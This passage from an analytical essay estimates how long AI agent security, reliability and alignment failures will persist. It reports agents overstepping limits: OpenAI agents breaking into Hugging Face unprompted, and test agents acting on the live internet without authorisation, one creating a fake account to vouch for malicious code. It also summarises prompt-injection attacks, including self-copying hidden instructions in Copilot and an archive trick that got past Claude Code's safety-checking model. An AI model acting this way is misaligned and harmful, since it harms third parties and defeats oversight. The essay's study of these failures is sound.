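In a second case, in June, hackers simply asked Meta's AI support bot to link other people's Instagram accounts to a new email address, and it did. Some of the accounts were well known. Willison doubts that this counts as prompt injection, since the bot was allowed to do something it shouldn't have been.

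Researchers found far more vulnerabilities than criminals are known to have used. Between January and August 2026, Willison described attacks researchers had demonstrated on seven products, including email, office and programming assistants. In one, hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft's Copilot copy them into each new document it helped write. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before the researcher published the attack, and still had no fix for the whole class of attacks.

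Serious attacks on agents therefore became possible much sooner than serious PC viruses did, but the known damage has so far been small. This early start doesn't mean that the difficult years will also end early.

### Waiting for a Challenger disaster

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after years of flying with a known defect that hadn't yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this habit the normalisation of deviance. Willison sees the same habit in programmers, himself included, who give agents nearly unlimited access because nothing has gone wrong yet. The worst outcome he imagined was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims publish.

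His record shows how hard such events are to time:

| Date | What Willison said |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, but something expensive was only a matter of time |
| January 2026 | A disaster within one year; he had made a similar prediction every six months, and "every six months it doesn't happen" |
| May 2026 | The disaster still hadn't happened |
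| August 2026 | He hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year |

The first entry comes from an interview with The Economist that Willison quoted on his blog. Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* that "with hindsight I did very badly" on the AI predictions he made in January 2025.

The attack on Cline looked much like his worst case, with a hijacked coding agent and a poisoned package, but it did little harm and didn't spread by itself. He was still waiting in May, so he evidently didn't count it. The July attack on Hugging Face did make headlines around the world, but it had no human attacker. People who forecast from the history of software security were expecting criminals to hijack agents, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone hijacking them.

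One reason for the delay may be that models have become harder to hijack. In a public challenge that Willison described in June, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal its secrets. In July a testing company tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and failed every time. The models were using "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether each action is safe. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most customers on 14 August.

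Less than two weeks later, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on it that he claimed worked 80% of the time. Rehberger got the agent to unpack an archive and run ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. The agent never obeyed a planted instruction, so tests of prompt injection would not have covered this attack.

Repeated false alarms don't show that a disaster won't happen. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate for events that haven't happened yet. It treats every possible rate as equally likely at first. After *n* periods without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* periods is

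*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Willison and others named prompt injection in the summer of 2022, and by August 2026 eight half-years had passed without such a disaster. The rule therefore gives a 1/10 chance of one in the next half-year and a 10/19 chance, or about 53%, in the next five years. If we count only the three half-years since agents came into wide use, the figures rise to 20% and 71%. By either count, a disaster is unlikely in any particular half-year but more likely than not within five years. These numbers are only a starting point, because the rule ignores both the growing number of agents and their improving defences.

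### What incident counts measure

Recorded AI incidents are rising steeply. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. That was up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

These figures depend heavily on who counts the incidents and how. Editors check each case for the AI Incident Database, which favours well-known incidents and English-language news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects cases automatically from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that editors also keep adding cases to past years, so recent totals may still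 grow.

Many of the incidents aren't failures of AI. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, criminals used faked videos to impersonate a Chinese actor and get money from his fans. The software did what its users wanted. Better technology could make such cases more common, so their number is weak evidence of whether AI is maturing.

Usage is growing too. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Dividing each year's incidents by those figures gives about 0.78 incidents per million weekly users for 2024 and 0.45 for 2025. The rate fell by about 40% even though the count rose by 55%, so the rising count doesn't prove that AI became less safe. The falling rate doesn't prove that AI became safer either, because ChatGPT's users are only a rough measure of all AI use and many incidents never reach a database.

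A survey of businesses is also ambiguous. Stanford HAI reports that 8% had an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. But among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and fewer thought they had handled their incidents well.

A more useful measure would be serious failures per million tasks, much as safety officials count aircraft accidents per million departures. Reliability, security and alignment would each need a separate rate, because a growing problem in one of them might not show up in an average. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something seriously objectionable in 1 in 400 coding tasks, or 2,500 per million. Outsiders can't calculate such rates unless developers publish how many tasks their agents carry out.

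### Forecasts about old software after PHP2Shell

The discovery of PHP2Shell in October 2026 prompted more forecasts, these about conventional software. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he expected "a couple years" in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". He thought the result would be good because hidden flaws would finally come to light. The security company VulnCheck told Reuters that the number of flaws people discover had doubled in a year, partly because of AI.

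Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, was less worried. He argued that AI tends to find exotic bugs that criminals would struggle to use.

Prince and Stenberg could both be right, since there can be many alarms but little damage. How bad the period becomes depends partly on the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Michael Daniel, the former White House official who expects a chaotic period, says this share has historically been 5% to 6% and sees no sign of an increase, according to Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). But if the share stays the same and researchers find 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000, attackers will exploit 100 to 120 instead of 50 to 60. Stenberg's view implies that the share should fall.

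Daniel also explains that companies may have to accept more breakdowns because attackers no longer leave them time to test every patch thoroughly before installing it. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown that costs $1 million, and an attack would cost $50 million. The expected cost of installing the patch at once is $10,000, so waiting is worse if it adds more than a 0.02% chance of an attack.

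Daniel hopes new programs will be safer within two or three years, but that depends on developers running AI tools on them before release. In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), the writer Anil Dash gives no date but expects it to be "a long time" before things feel more secure. He compares the task to the repairs before the year 2000, when programmers had to fix software that stored years as two digits. Unlike today's defenders, those programmers knew what the fault was and when they had to fix it by.

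Prince's estimate of a couple of years may be reasonable for the worst of the disruption. Repairing everything will take longer, because many owners of old software install patches late or never. But neither estimate applies to AI systems themselves.

### Separate estimates for AI

The estimate for **reliability** has the best evidence, because researchers have measured it over several generations of models. If the trend in time horizons continues, agents that complete a narrow job half the time today would take 24 to 66 months to complete it 99% to 99.9% of the time, or up to about nine years on the less favourable curve. Two to nine years is therefore a reasonable range for jobs whose results a program can check. Jobs with no clear limits will probably take longer. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took 11 years to reach the public. If general-purpose agents take as long, counting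 from 2025, they will become dependable around 2036. That could be optimistic, because Waymo could choose which roads to drive on.

The security of AI agents depends on what companies allow them to do. Researchers published workable designs for restricted agents in 2025. In conventional software, the switch to a new design took about five years once the design worked and a few companies could make it the default. Agents with narrow permissions could therefore become reasonably secure around 2030, if companies accept that these agents will be less useful.

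Web applications are the closest past case for agents that read anything and can do almost anything. Counting 12 to 25 years from 2022 gives 2034 to 2047, though no past case supports an upper limit. The earlier date depends on someone finding an equivalent of the parameterised query, or on models becoming so resistant that attackers give up. Central updates could shorten the period, but only once someone has invented a fix.

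For **alignment**, no past case supports an estimate of how long failures will last. Reward hacking has been a problem since at least 1994, but for most of that time few people worked on it.

Trends in failure rates can't yet show how long the period will last, because the measured rates depend so much on the conditions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks with internet access and some safeguards switched off. Willison reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. One agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project and created a second account to vouch for it. The attempts failed. Still, the rate of unauthorised action, about one in six, is roughly 60 times the rate of objectionable actions that OpenAI measured in ordinary coding work.

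AI agents that devise fixes could make failures that are already measured well rarer within a few years. To estimate how long other failures will last, developers would need to run the same measurements on several successive models in ordinary use, and show that the models weren't just getting better at avoiding detection.
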